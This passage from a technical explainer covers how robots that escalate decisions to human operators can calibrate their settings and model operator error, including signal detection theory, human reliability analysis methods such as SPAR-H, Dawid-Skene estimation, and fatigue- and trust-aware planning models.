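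The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later work. Three hundred answers from one careful operator are weak evidence about the rest of the staff, and answers from one shift are likely to share the same conditions. The uncertainty in the bound on e adds to the uncertainty from calibration. If the coverage guarantee has a 1 percent chance of failing because of an unlucky calibration set, and the bound on e has a 5 percent chance of being too low, both hold with a probability of at least 94 percent.

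A designer who only needs the product h·e at one fixed setting can estimate it directly with fewer cases. They can run the robot on ordinary cases and count how often it asks, has the correct option on its list and gets a wrong answer. If this never happens in 300 cases, the product is below about 1 percent, and the designer doesn't have to wait for the robot to ask 300 questions.

### Calibrating robot and operator as one system

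A designer can extend this idea by treating the robot and its operator as a single system and counting the tasks that the pair fails. Suppose the designer fixes the robot's settings in advance, runs 400 tasks with real operators, and sees 40 failures. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard statistical bound that Straitouri and colleagues use, adds a margin of √(ln 20 / 800), or about 6 percentage points, to the 10 percent failure rate. With 95 percent confidence, the pair completes at least about 84 percent of such tasks. This bound does not assume that the operator's help is accurate. If the test uses the physical robot, the bound also accounts for dropped objects and misread scenes, which KnowNo's theorem leaves out.

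Choosing the best setting in this way is harder than checking one. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) gives a batch method that calibrates decisions directly, without prediction sets. It tests a range of settings from cautious to bold on n recorded examples and picks the boldest whose average loss is at most ε − (1 − ε)/n. The expected loss on a new case is then at most ε. The proof requires exchangeable cases and a loss that never falls as the settings become bolder. The second condition can fail with a fallible operator, because a more cautious robot asks more questions and may complete fewer tasks. Lidard and colleagues' calibration avoids this problem by testing each combination of settings separately. A designer could in principle use it with "the pair failed the task" as the loss, although Lidard and colleagues did not.

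Such methods also require knowing what would have happened under every setting. A computer can score the same scene repeatedly, but a person who has already answered a question can't come to it fresh with a longer list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez dealt with this by spreading the combinations of image and list over 715 questionnaires. They also developed a search that needs fewer answers. It assumes that someone who finds the correct label in a long list would also have found it in a shorter one, so one answer gives information about many settings. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because it concerns what the same person would have done in a situation that did not occur. In their data, the search found better settings than an earlier method based on a simplified model of human choice. However, it looks for the highest accuracy and does not guarantee a minimum.

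A joint calibration result holds only for the particular pair of robot and operator that was tested. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that the cases and the people's answers come from a fixed distribution, and new staff or a redesigned screen would violate that. Adding their "Other" option to the screen, for example, changed how accurate people were. After such a change, joint calibration requires repeating the whole test, while separate calibration in a single-step task keeps ε and h and needs new trials only for e. Replacing the language model is worse under either method, because it changes which cases the robot escalates and what the operator sees on the list, so the old value of e is no longer valid either.

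Another approach is to keep adjusting the robot during use. The online method of Lekeufack and colleagues has a setting λ, where a lower value means more caution, and updates it after every decision:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ).

Here ℓₜ is the loss from the latest decision, between 0 and 1, and η is the size of the adjustment. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a failure lowers λ by 0.095 and a success raises it by 0.005, so 19 successes offset one failure. The average loss approaches ε or less over time, whatever the sequence of cases, even if the operators change. Because the guarantee covers only the long-run average, it allows a run of failures after a shift change and does not limit the risk of any single decision.

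The proof also requires a setting cautious enough to keep the loss at or below ε. If the robot's most cautious setting is to ask about everything, its loss there is the operator's error rate over all cases. If that rate exceeds ε, no setting meets this requirement. Each operator error then makes the robot ask more, which creates more opportunities for error. Making a safe stop the most cautious setting avoids this problem, provided the loss measures harm and not unfinished tasks.

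The update also depends on finding out whether each decision was right, which a deployed robot often cannot do. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends online calibration to robots that learn from a human expert who gives feedback only some of the time. The expert's feedback serves as the correct answer, so the calibration would treat an expert's mistake as correct.

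## How can an operator's errors be modelled as probabilities?

The simplest model of human error is a fixed error rate, e, and the corrected bounds need no other information about the operator. Richer models let the error rate depend on the situation, the operator's caution, the stakes or the working conditions, but they need more data and more assumptions.

### One fixed error rate

With a fixed error rate, each reply is wrong with probability e, regardless of the question or whether earlier replies were correct. Measuring e on escalated cases is enough for a designer to calculate an average completion rate.

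Multiplying error rates makes the model misleading. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026) give a deliberately simplified example in *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, which discusses robots that handle radioactive waste inside sealed cabinets called gloveboxes. A person fails at 5 percent of tasks and fails to recover from 5 percent of those failures, so the overall failure rate is only 0.25 percent. They describe the underlying 95 percent success rate as an informal figure for human performance that probably comes from tests such as image recognition.

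The multiplication is valid only if recovery is no harder in the cases where the first attempt failed. Suppose that 90 percent of scenes are clear and the person errs on 1 percent of them, while 10 percent are murky and the person errs on 41 percent. The average error rate is still 5 percent. But if a second attempt at the same scene has the same chance of error, both attempts fail in about 1.7 percent of scenes, nearly seven times the 0.25 percent given by multiplying the average rates. Murky scenes are a realistic concern in gloveboxes, which often have small hatches and clouded surfaces that hamper both people and cameras.

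A fixed rate also leaves out tiredness and learning, which require a model whose rate changes over time.

### A table of error rates by situation

The school bus example assumed that the operator was wrong 5 percent of the time whether the signals were on or off. Real operators may be much better at recognising one situation than the other. Statisticians allow for this with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each reply in each true situation.

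Suppose a robot asks its operator whether there is a hazard ahead and continues if the answer is "no hazard". Suppose also that 1 percent of its prompts concern a real hazard. An operator who always answers "no hazard" is 99 percent accurate, but in the table this operator's error rate is 100 percent for hazards and zero for harmless scenes. A second operator catches 90 percent of hazards and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of harmless scenes. This operator is only 95 percent accurate, so a manager who ranked staff by accuracy would prefer the first.

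The table also shows how much a reply should change the robot's estimate of the risk. Before the robot asks, the probability of a hazard is 1 percent. A "no hazard" from the first operator leaves it at 1 percent, because that operator would have said the same whether or not there was a hazard. The same reply from the second operator lowers it to about 0.1 percent. If the second operator answers "hazard", the probability rises to only about 15 percent, because false alarms from the many harmless scenes outnumber the real detections. The robot should still stop, but most of these stops will be unnecessary.

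With k situations and m possible replies, the table contains k × (m − 1) independent numbers, so two situations and two replies give two. The Austin prompt could separate three situations: a school bus with active signals, a school bus without them, and some other vehicle. If the only replies are "yes" and "no", its table needs three independent numbers.

An operator's errors on hazards this rare are slow to measure on the job, since observing 300 hazards would take 30,000 prompts. Staging hazards in a simulator is quicker, but an operator who expects a hazard in every second scene may answer differently from one who expects it in every hundredth. The table cannot represent this effect because it records only what operators do, not why they do it.

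### Signal detection theory

Psychologists and engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s, partly to describe how people read radar screens. It splits performance into sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a hazard from a harmless scene, and the response threshold, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a hazard.

In the standard model, each scene gives the operator an impression of danger with some strength x. For harmless scenes, x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For hazards, the curve has the same width but a higher mean, d′ ("d-prime"). The operator answers "hazard" if x exceeds a threshold c. A better camera or more skill increases d′, while an instruction to be more careful lowers c.

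Both numbers follow from the table. The operator with a 5 percent false alarm rate has a threshold of 1.64, because 5 percent of a standard bell curve lies above that point. For the operator to catch 90 percent of hazards at this threshold, the hazard curve must be centred 1.28 above it, so d′ is 1.64 + 1.28, or about 2.93.

The same operator can produce very different results by moving the threshold. If p is the probability of a hazard, a person who wants to keep the total cost of errors as low as possible should set it at

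c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)].

When hazards are rare, the first ratio is large and the best threshold is high. The second ratio is small when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and this lowers the best threshold. The table shows the outcomes for 10,000 prompts, 100 of which concern real hazards. The last three rows describe the same person with the same d′.

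| How the operator answers | Threshold c | Hazards missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no hazard" | none | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| As in the example above | 1.64 | 10 | 495 | 95% |
| To be right as often as possible | 3.03 | 54 | 12 | 99.3% |
| As if a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm | 1.46 | 7 | 715 | 93% |

An operator who tries to be right as often as possible misses more than half the hazards. The remedy is to tell operators how much harm a miss does, or to stop rewarding them for raw accuracy. Training them to recognise hazards would not address the problem, because their eyesight and skill are not at fault. However, at the most cautious threshold in the table, the robot stops needlessly 715 times to avoid 47 of the misses.

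The theory also explains why an operator can miss more hazards on the job than in staged tests. If half the test scenes contain hazards, the threshold that maximises accuracy is 1.46, and the operator catches 93 percent of hazards. On the job, where only 1 percent of prompts concern hazards, the accuracy-maximising threshold is 3.03, and the same operator catches 46 percent. Real people don't adjust their thresholds this precisely, but a designer who uses the miss rate from a balanced test in a safety calculation could greatly underestimate how often the operator will miss hazards on the job.

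A researcher can estimate d′ and c from just a hit rate and a false alarm rate by assuming that both bell curves have the same width. Checking that assumption requires results at several thresholds, which the researcher can get by asking operators how confident they are. The model fits best when a scene varies mainly in one respect, such as how clearly a signal stands out. It fits badly when the operator misunderstands the question or when the hazard is outside the camera's view. If the hazard is out of view, the image contains no evidence of it, and the only threshold that would catch it is one at which the operator always reports a hazard.

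### Noisily rational choice

Many robot questions ask for the best of several actions. In a common model of such choices, people tend to choose the better option but don't always do so, and large mistakes are less likely than small ones. Each option a has a utility U(a), a number for how good its outcome is. The person chooses it with probability

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / [sum of exp(β × U) over all the options].

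An operator's errors can be modelled by making the probability of choosing each option proportional to exp(β × utility), so better options are exponentially more likely. Economists call this the logit model, and robotics researchers often call it Boltzmann rationality. The parameter β measures how reliably the person follows the utilities. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach always choosing the best option. With two options, a utility gap of 1 and β = 3, the better option has probability 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or about 95 percent. This falls to 57 percent if the gap is 0.1 and rises to 99.8 percent if the gap is 2.

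Unlike a fixed error rate, the model accounts for the fact that an operator choosing between two almost equally good routes will often pick the slightly worse one, which hardly matters. It also predicts more errors when the list of options is longer. With one good option and four that are each worse by 1, the operator picks the good one with a probability of 83 percent, down from 95 percent with a single worse option. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found the same tendency in real people, although their results don't show that people follow this formula.

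To fit β, a researcher needs the utilities as well as recorded choices, because the choices alone determine only the product of β and the utility gap. Someone who chooses correctly 95 percent of the time could have β = 3 with a gap of 1, or β = 1 with a gap of 3. The predicted error rate also depends on how the designer lists the options. If a wrong option, "the metal bowl", is listed again as "the steel bowl", the formula treats them as two separate wrong options and the predicted error rate rises from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, although the actual choice hasn't changed.

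A more serious objection is that the model treats errors as random slips around the correct utilities, while real mistakes are often systematic. If glare hides a stop arm, a sensible operator may conclude that the road is clear and choose "go". To that operator, the utility gap between the right and wrong actions is −1 instead of 1. With β = 3, they pick the wrong action 95 percent of the time, and a more rational operator, with a higher β, would pick it even more often.

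This makes the model's estimates most optimistic for the most serious errors. If driving past an active school bus is worse than waiting by 5 units of utility, the model at β = 3 puts the probability of the operator choosing to drive past at about 3 in 10 million. That figure assumes the operator sees the signals and is aware that the car will act on the reply, which may not have been true in Austin.

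A designer can partly fix this by modelling what the operator believes as well as what they want. In this model, the operator is more likely to choose options with higher expected utility, but judges that utility from a view of the scene that may be wrong. The model can account for glare or a misleading camera angle, but it requires data on what operators see and conclude as well as which button they press.

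### Human reliability analysis

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods that predict the probability of a human error from the task and the conditions. Nuclear engineers developed it because they needed error probabilities for emergencies too rare to estimate by counting mistakes. Most HRA methods start with a nominal human error probability (HEP) and multiply it by factors for conditions such as time pressure, training and the quality of the controls.

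THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is the oldest of the well-known methods. An analyst breaks a task into small steps, looks up a nominal error probability for each and adjusts it for the conditions. Multiplying these probabilities can understate the risk, because a person who has made one error may be more likely to make the next, so the analyst also chooses one of five levels of dependence between steps. For a second step with a nominal error probability of 0.05, low dependence raises the probability after a first error to (1 + 19 × 0.05)/20, or about 0.10, and high dependence raises it to (1 + 0.05)/2, or about 0.53. In the glovebox example, high dependence would raise the overall failure rate from 0.25 percent to 2.6 percent.

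HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, assigns a nominal human error probability (HEP) to a whole task. For a routine, well-practised, rapid task, the nominal HEP is 0.02. Shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11, and the analyst judges how much of that maximum effect applies. At 40 percent, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, which gives an HEP of 0.10.

SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out in NUREG/CR-6883, simplifies the estimation of human error probabilities (HEPs). It assigns a nominal HEP of 0.01 to diagnosis and 0.001 to action, then adjusts these for eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the human-machine interface, fitness for duty, and work processes.

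Take an operator with less than six months' experience who has to diagnose a moderately complex scene in barely adequate time, with everything else normal. For diagnosis, SPAR-H multiplies by 10 for low experience, 2 for moderate complexity and 10 for barely adequate time. The combined factor F is 200, and 0.01 × 200 = 2, which cannot be a probability. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a corrected formula, in which N is the nominal HEP:

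HEP = (N × F) / (N × (F − 1) + 1) = 2 / 2.99 ≈ 0.67.

Oddly, the correction can lower the calculated error probability when the scene gets harder. If the scene were of normal complexity, only two factors would be unfavourable, so the correction would not apply and the HEP would be 0.01 × 100 = 1, compared with 0.67 for the harder scene.

Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, acknowledge that NUREG/CR-6883 does not clearly explain where the multipliers came from, and trace most of them to THERP. A robot designer who uses SPAR-H's multipliers is therefore largely using an older method's figures for power plant work.

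#### How well the predictions match observed errors

The most informative test is the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014). Fourteen licensed crews worked through emergencies in a full-scale control room simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts used various HRA methods to predict how the crews had performed, without knowing the results. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions.

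The predictions for the same event differed by up to a factor of 100 in emergencies with a ruptured steam generator tube, even after the organisers left out the highest and lowest value for each event. In emergencies with a loss of feedwater, they differed by about a factor of 10. No method was consistently cautious or consistently optimistic, so an analyst cannot rely on any one of them to err on the safe side.

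As a group, the methods ranked the hardest tube-rupture events in roughly the right order, but many underestimated how often crews would fail at them, often because analysts treated diagnosis poorly. Analysts tended to assume written procedures would guide every crew along the same path. Some noticed the conditions that later caused trouble but did not raise their error probabilities to match.

Two versions of one task show how much the situation affects how often crews fail. In both, the crews had to identify and isolate the steam generator with the ruptured tube, and failure was defined the same way. In the basic version, one of 14 crews took too long. In the complex version, the radiation readings that normally point to the rupture were missing and a steam line had also broken, and seven of 14 crews failed to finish in time.

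In another scenario, two of three water-level gauges were stuck at readings that looked safe, and the crews had to start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry. Seven of the ten crews failed. Of the three that succeeded, only one had recognised the faulty gauges. The other two started cooling because the reactor pressure had risen as a result of their own earlier actions. Simply counting successes would wrongly record these two as correct diagnoses. A robot operator can likewise give the right answer for a reason that will fail in the next scene.

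All seven crews that missed the first deadline started cooling before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most analysts had used THERP's dependence rules and predicted many more second failures. By the time the crews started cooling, the faulty readings had become flat lines that were easier to recognise, and a competing task had ended. For robot operators, this suggests that a second attempt helps most when it brings new information, such as another camera angle. Asking the same question about the same picture may achieve little.

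The study's evidence is limited. For easy events with no failures in 14 trials, the NRC calculated a 90 percent range for the error probability of 0.0001 to 0.13, which is so wide that hardly any prediction could be proved wrong. Nearly every method had only one team, so the spread could reflect differences between analysts as much as differences between methods.

#### Moving the methods to robot supervision

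The NRC considers its results valid mainly for actions in reactor control rooms, though it expects the lessons about HRA to apply more widely. A reactor crew works as a team, with detailed procedures and often many minutes to act, whereas a remote assistant may have seconds, a small video image and nobody to consult. Engineers who adapted SPAR-H to the petroleum industry proposed changes to its factors, levels and multipliers, and supervising robots differs from control-room work even more than petroleum work does.

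The weakest point is probably SPAR-H's multiplier for the interface, which is 1 if the interface is adequate, 10 if it is poor and 50 if it is missing or misleading. For a diagnosis under otherwise normal conditions, the human error probability is therefore 0.01, 0.10 or 0.50, depending on which rating the analyst chooses. A remote operator depends on the interface for everything they know about the scene, and two analysts could easily disagree about whether a delayed, low-resolution video feed is "poor" or "misleading".

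Newer methods have not settled this. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) presents a successor method by NRC staff. In *InSight-R*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) object that IDHEAS-ECA's criteria for interfaces are vague and qualitative, that it relies on expert judgement which others struggle to reproduce, and that little data supports its categories of mental work, such as detection and decision making. They propose recording how operators use the screen and flagging the steps where errors or unusually long delays cluster. They write about nuclear plants, but also point out that "unmanned" systems still depend on people for maintenance and remote intervention.

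Unlike reactor engineers, the designers of a robot fleet can count operator errors directly, because the fleet escalates decisions every day. HRA is most useful before those counts exist, when it gives designers a list of conditions to test and a rough idea of which ones will do the most damage. Its numbers are weak evidence that e is below 1 percent.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

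Counting an operator's errors requires someone to establish the right answer to every question, which is slow and sometimes impossible. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate error rates from disagreements alone. One of their examples used several anaesthetists' judgements of whether patients were fit for surgery.

Several operators answer the same set of questions, and each has their own table of error rates. The method starts by guessing the right answers, for example by majority vote. It uses these guesses to estimate every operator's table, then uses the tables to recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to operators who seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

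A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose three operators answer yes-or-no questions with error rates e₁, e₂ and e₃, which are the same for both answers, and that their errors are independent. Two operators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate A₁₂ at which operators 1 and 2 agree satisfies

2A₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

The other two pairs give matching equations, and together the three equations determine all three error rates. If operators 1 and 2 agree on 86 percent of questions, 1 and 3 on 77 percent, and 2 and 3 on 74 percent, then

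(1 − 2e₁)² = (0.72 × 0.54) / 0.48 = 0.81,

so e₁ is 5 percent. The same calculation gives 10 percent for operator 2 and 20 percent for operator 3, and nobody has had to look up a single right answer. The solution assumes that the operators are right more often than not. Otherwise, rates of 95, 90 and 80 percent would fit the agreements equally well.

The method needs several operators to answer the same prompts, which is expensive if each prompt normally goes to one person. Error rates in rare situations also remain hard to estimate. If 1 percent of 1,000 prompts concern hazards, the estimate of each operator's miss rate rests on about ten scenes, which the method must also identify.

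Shared mistakes distort the estimates more, because the method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose that in 10 percent of scenes, a misleading camera angle causes all three operators to give the same wrong answer, while their error rates in the other scenes stay the same. Operator 1's true error rate rises from 5 to 14.5 percent. But each pair of operators now agrees more often, on 87.4, 79.3 and 76.6 percent of questions, so operator 1's estimated error rate falls to 4.6 percent even though the true rate has almost tripled.

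Adding operators does not solve this if they all watch the same video feed. An engineer could mix in scenes whose correct answer someone has checked in person, or give some operators a different view. If neither is possible, the engineer can avoid probabilities and assume that the operator gives the worst possible reply within stated limits.

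## How can errors be modelled when the operator tires, learns or loses trust?

An operator may make more mistakes at the end of a long shift than at the start, and a new recruit may make fewer after a month. To allow for such changes, the robot has to estimate the operator's present condition. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) treats this condition as a hidden state that changes randomly. The system infers the state from the outcomes of the operator's actions.

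In this setting, the system decides at each step whether a human or an automatic controller operates the robot. The same reasoning applies to an operator who answers questions instead of controlling the robot, provided the robot can find out whether the answers were right.

### What earlier planners assumed

In many planners, a request for help is modelled as certain to succeed. A system that Basich and colleagues published in 2020 drives a car until safety is at risk, then hands over to a person, who is modelled as a perfect driver. Costen and colleagues point out that such a system will make poor choices whenever the automation would have outperformed the human.

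Other planners allow for human error but simplify how it changes. A 2021 planner for a shared-control wheelchair allows for the user overlooking risks, but assumes that their performance never changes with practice or tiredness. A 2016 method by Feng and colleagues, the source of the drone example below, includes fatigue, but the operator always tires after a fixed number of steps. Costen and colleagues object that people differ in how quickly they tire. Some models let fatigue develop by chance, but they assume that the system can detect when it happens.

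### The stochastic operator model

The model gives each operator a set of performance states, such as "alert" and "tired". Each state has its own probabilities for what happens when that operator is in control. The probabilities of moving between states are set separately for working and resting, so a designer can model an operator who tires while working and recovers during breaks.

Costen and colleagues build these parts into a mixed-observability MDP, a POMDP that separates the visible part of the state from the hidden part. The robot can observe its own position and what it has achieved, so it only needs a belief about the operators. It updates this belief after each step based on how likely the outcome was under each performance state, without needing a camera or heart-rate sensor on the operator.

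In one example, a drone has to take a good photo at each of four locations. A photo is good with probability 0.9 if an alert human is in control, 0.3 if the human is tired and 0.6 if the drone flies itself. Another attempt at the same location uses 20 units of petrol, and a flight to a different one uses 60. The system should therefore use the human while they are alert and the automation once they are tired, but it can't observe whether the human is tired.

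After each task, an alert human becomes tired with probability

1 − (1/2)^(1/n).

With n = 7, the chance of tiring on each task is about 9.4 percent. Under the formula, n is the number of tasks after which the human is as likely to be tired as alert, although Costen and colleagues describe it as the average number of tasks before fatigue. That average is about 10.6 tasks. In this example, a tired human never recovers, even while the automation is flying.

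### What one failed photo reveals

Suppose the system is 80 percent sure that the human is alert. This starting belief is illustrative, since the drone example itself begins with a human who is certainly alert. The human's expected chance of a good photo is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, well above the automation's 0.6. The human then takes a bad photo, which happens 10 percent of the time with an alert human and 70 percent with a tired one. Bayes' rule gives

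P(alert | bad photo) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36.

The human's expected chance of success falls to 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.3, or about 0.52, which is below the automation's. A good photo would have raised the belief that the human is not tired to 92 percent. The calculation ignores the possibility that the human became tired during the task. Including it lowers the belief from 36 to 33 percent when n = 7.

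It may still be worth giving the human another try, because the next photo also gives evidence of whether they are alert. Suppose all four good photos are still needed and there is no new fatigue. The automation alone would need 6.7 attempts on average. If the human stays in control until their next bad photo and the automation then takes over for good, the average is 6.5. The human is more likely than the automation to fail the next photo, but if they succeed, they are probably alert for the remaining locations. With new fatigue at n = 7, this small advantage disappears.

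The system learns nothing about the operator while the automation is in control. If it stops using an alert operator who happened to misjudge one photo, it collects no evidence that would correct that decision.

### Tests with simulated operators

Costen and colleagues compared their own method of controlling the drone with two others, in 2,000 simulated missions for each setting. One followed Feng and colleagues in assuming that the human tires after exactly n tasks. The other guessed the human's state at random, using the correct probability of fatigue but ignoring how the photos had turned out.

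When all three methods had the right value of n, the stochastic operator model used the least petrol, but the savings were modest. The averages for all the methods lay between about 520 and 545 units. The third method's poor results show that the system has to use evidence about the current operator as well as the average rate at which people tire.

The differences were larger when the fatigue model was wrong. Costen and colleagues planned for n = 7 and then varied the true value from 1 to 13. When the human tired sooner than expected, the method with fixed fatigue kept the human in control through repeated failures, and its average petrol use rose above 600 units. The method with the stochastic model responded to the failures by switching to the automation, so its petrol use stayed close to what it would have been with the correct n.

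The second experiment used the computer game Angry Birds, in which players catapult birds at pigs hidden in a structure. Each game had five birds and six pigs, and before every shot the system chose between an automatic player and a simulated human, played by one of two computer programs. The skilled program had won the Angry Birds AI competition in 2013 and 2014, while the unskilled one aimed at a random pig and ignored obstacles. The system was not told which program was playing the human. It learned typical results for each player from 150 recorded games. Costen and colleagues compared it with a planner that treated the two simulated humans as one average player.

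The two planners hit about the same number of pigs when nearly all the humans were skilled or nearly all were unskilled. The planner with the stochastic model did better when 25, 50 or 75 percent were skilled, because it could use a missed easy shot to update its estimate of the current player's skill. It also beat the average-player planner when both assumed that 50 percent were skilled and the true share was anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. In that test, it did not perform significantly worse than a version given the true share.

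No people took part in either experiment. The researchers gave the system the wrong rate of fatigue or the wrong share of skilled players, but always gave it accurate success rates for each performance state. A real designer would have to estimate those success rates too. If the system assumes that a tired operator succeeds 30 percent of the time and the true rate is 60 percent, it will treat each failure as stronger evidence of fatigue than it is.

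Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023), two of whom worked on the 2020 car planner, responded to the criticism in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*. They accept that their earlier work treated the human as a "stationary black box oracle", but object that the stochastic operator model gives control entirely to one party at a time and that each party follows a fixed plan. In their example, a robot can drive on normal roads but needs an expert to cross ice on the way to the best destination. If the robot plans alone, it heads for a worse destination, so the expert has to take over from the start to reach the best one, whereas a joint plan needs the expert only for the ice.

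Mahmud and colleagues include intermediate levels of control, such as a robot that drives itself but needs a person's approval for an action. This is closer to the remote assistance in Austin. However, they assume that the system can observe each operator's condition, which is reasonable when the operator is busy or has a poor network connection, but much less so when the operator is tired.

### Operators who learn

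Neither experiment tested learning, because the drone's operator only got worse and the game players' skill was fixed. The model can represent learning with a "novice" state and a "skilled" state. If a novice has a 5 percent chance of becoming skilled after each task, half of all novices will be skilled after about 14 tasks. A system that plans only for the next task may stop asking a novice for help after a few failures, which prevents the novice from getting the practice they need to improve.

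Fatigue and learning are hard to tell apart when they occur together. A tired expert and an alert novice might both succeed 60 percent of the time, so a single success or failure doesn't show which one is responding. The distinction matters because the expert needs a break and the novice needs practice. The system can only distinguish them by tracking performance over a longer period, for example by checking whether it recovers after a rest.

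Two states are also a crude description of skill. Ability can instead be a number θ between 0 and 1, with a belief about its value. *Planning with Hidden Parameter Polynomial MDPs* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to update this belief exactly if every probability in the model is a polynomial in the unknown numbers, such as 0.1 + 0.9θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief by the probability of what happened, so a belief that starts as a polynomial remains one. The usual method is to keep a few hundred sample values of θ and adjust their weights, which works badly if none of the samples is close to the true value.

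They tested the method on a grid puzzle and a simulated underwater glider in uncertain currents, not on operators. The glider reached its goal in all 100 runs, while the sample-based versions failed in 64 to 100 percent of their runs. On the puzzle, one of those versions did about as well as the exact method with a suitable number of samples. The polynomial grows with every observation, so for the glider the researchers periodically replaced it with a simpler approximation.

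A year later, the group applied the method to an operator of unknown ability whom several robots share, in *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024). In one simulation, the operator succeeds at many of the first robot's tasks with probability 0.1 + 0.9θ and at some of the second robot's with probability 0.05 + 0.8θ. If every value of θ is equally likely at first, the expected success rates are 0.55 and 0.45. One success on the first robot's task raises them to about 0.67 and 0.56, so the second robot's estimate of the operator changes even though it hasn't asked for help.

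All the robots therefore use the same belief about the operator. At each step, every robot calculates its expected gain from the operator's help, and the operator helps the robot with the largest gain. Robots that plan separately tend to undervalue requests whose main benefit is information for the other robots, so the researchers add a bonus for reducing the uncertainty about θ. In the simulation with two robots, a moderate bonus performed as well as planning for both robots together, while a very small or very large one did worse.

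Costen and colleagues then had four robots navigate a simulated city with an operator whose success rates were unknown. Rewards in this task are all penalties, and the average was −132, better than the −200 for an earlier method that treats the success rates as known. Each robot had two minutes to calculate its request, which is far too slow for a car stopped in traffic, although they expect faster code to reduce this time. They assume that the operator's ability stays constant throughout a run and leave changes in ability to future work. The 2024 system can therefore learn an unknown ability but can't track changes in it, while the 2022 model can represent an operator who tires, but only if the success rates are known.

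### Trust as a hidden state

People who supervise a robot interrupt good actions if they trust it too little and let bad ones continue if they trust it too much. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) model trust as a hidden state that is either high or low and estimate its behaviour from experiments with people.

Participants watched a simulated robot pick objects from grocery shelves. In each trial, the robot either tried to pick up the object or asked the participant to do it with a joystick. If the robot tried, the participant could let it continue or take over. The robot succeeded in 97 percent of easy trials and 75 percent of hard ones, in which an obstacle blocked the direct path to the object. A successful attempt by the robot scored 3 points, a request for help 1, a takeover 0 and a failure −4.

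The researchers recruited 39 students, each of whom completed 71 trials, and fitted the model to the data from 33 of them. They excluded the other six for behaviour such as inattention, repeatedly checking their phones or not following basic instructions. Excluding them makes sense in a study of trust, but real operators may behave the same way, and the fitted model does not cover that behaviour.

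In easy trials, people almost always let the robot continue. In hard trials, they did so 94 percent of the time in the model's high-trust state and 43 percent in its low-trust state. A failure moved a person from high to low trust with probability 0.71 in an easy trial and 0.33 in a hard one. A success restored trust with probability 0.64 in a hard trial but had no effect in an easy one. Requests for help in hard trials seemed to restore trust with probability 0.13.

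Mangalindan and colleagues also asked participants to rate their trust on an 11-point scale. The ratings rose with the model's estimates, which supports calling the hidden state "trust". But nobody chose the three lowest ratings, and the estimates for low trust are uncertain. The estimate of 0.13 has an error of ±0.17, so the requests may have had no effect on trust.

The best policy under this model never asks for help in easy trials. In hard trials, it asks unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. The scores largely explain this threshold, and the longer-term effects on trust seem to make little difference to it. If the person does not interrupt, an attempt in a hard trial is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Interruptions lower this to about 1.18 points with a trusting person and 0.54 with a distrustful one, while asking is always worth 1. Attempting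 and asking are therefore equally good when the probability of high trust is about 0.73.

But the uncertain 0.13 can change the robot's behaviour a lot. The model puts the initial probability of high trust at 0.82. If the person interrupts in a hard trial, which the model treats like a failure, the probability falls to about 0.57 and the robot starts asking for help in hard trials. With the estimate of 0.13, the robot must ask four times before the probability is back above the threshold. If the true value were 0.30, two requests would be enough. If it were zero, the robot would keep asking in every hard trial, because success in easy trials doesn't restore trust.

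A second experiment compared this policy with one that ignores trust. Twenty new students took part, and the researchers used the data from 18. Each student worked with both policies in random order, for 40 trials each. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the other, a statistically significant difference. Participants also reported more trust in the robot after the trust-aware policy. The policy that ignored trust never asked for help, because the researchers had estimated that an attempt in a hard trial was worth 1.02 points and asking was worth 1. A slightly different estimate would have made it ask in every hard trial, but the researchers did not test a policy that did so.

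The experiment shows that a robot can benefit from estimating trust, but it doesn't measure how trust affects the accuracy of help, because every request scored 1 point however well the person did the task. The model also assumes that people can't tell which attempts will fail. In the model, people with low trust stop 57 percent of attempts in hard trials, whether or not those attempts would have succeeded. In signal detection terms, trust changes their threshold, but their sensitivity is zero. To predict wrong approvals and wrong refusals, a designer would need separate error rates for good and bad attempts at each level of trust.

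### When the outcome comes late or never

The drone's system learns about its operator because it finds out immediately whether each photo is good. Many robots never get such clear feedback. In Austin, no crash followed the operator's wrong answer, so a system that learned only from crashes would have counted that answer as correct.

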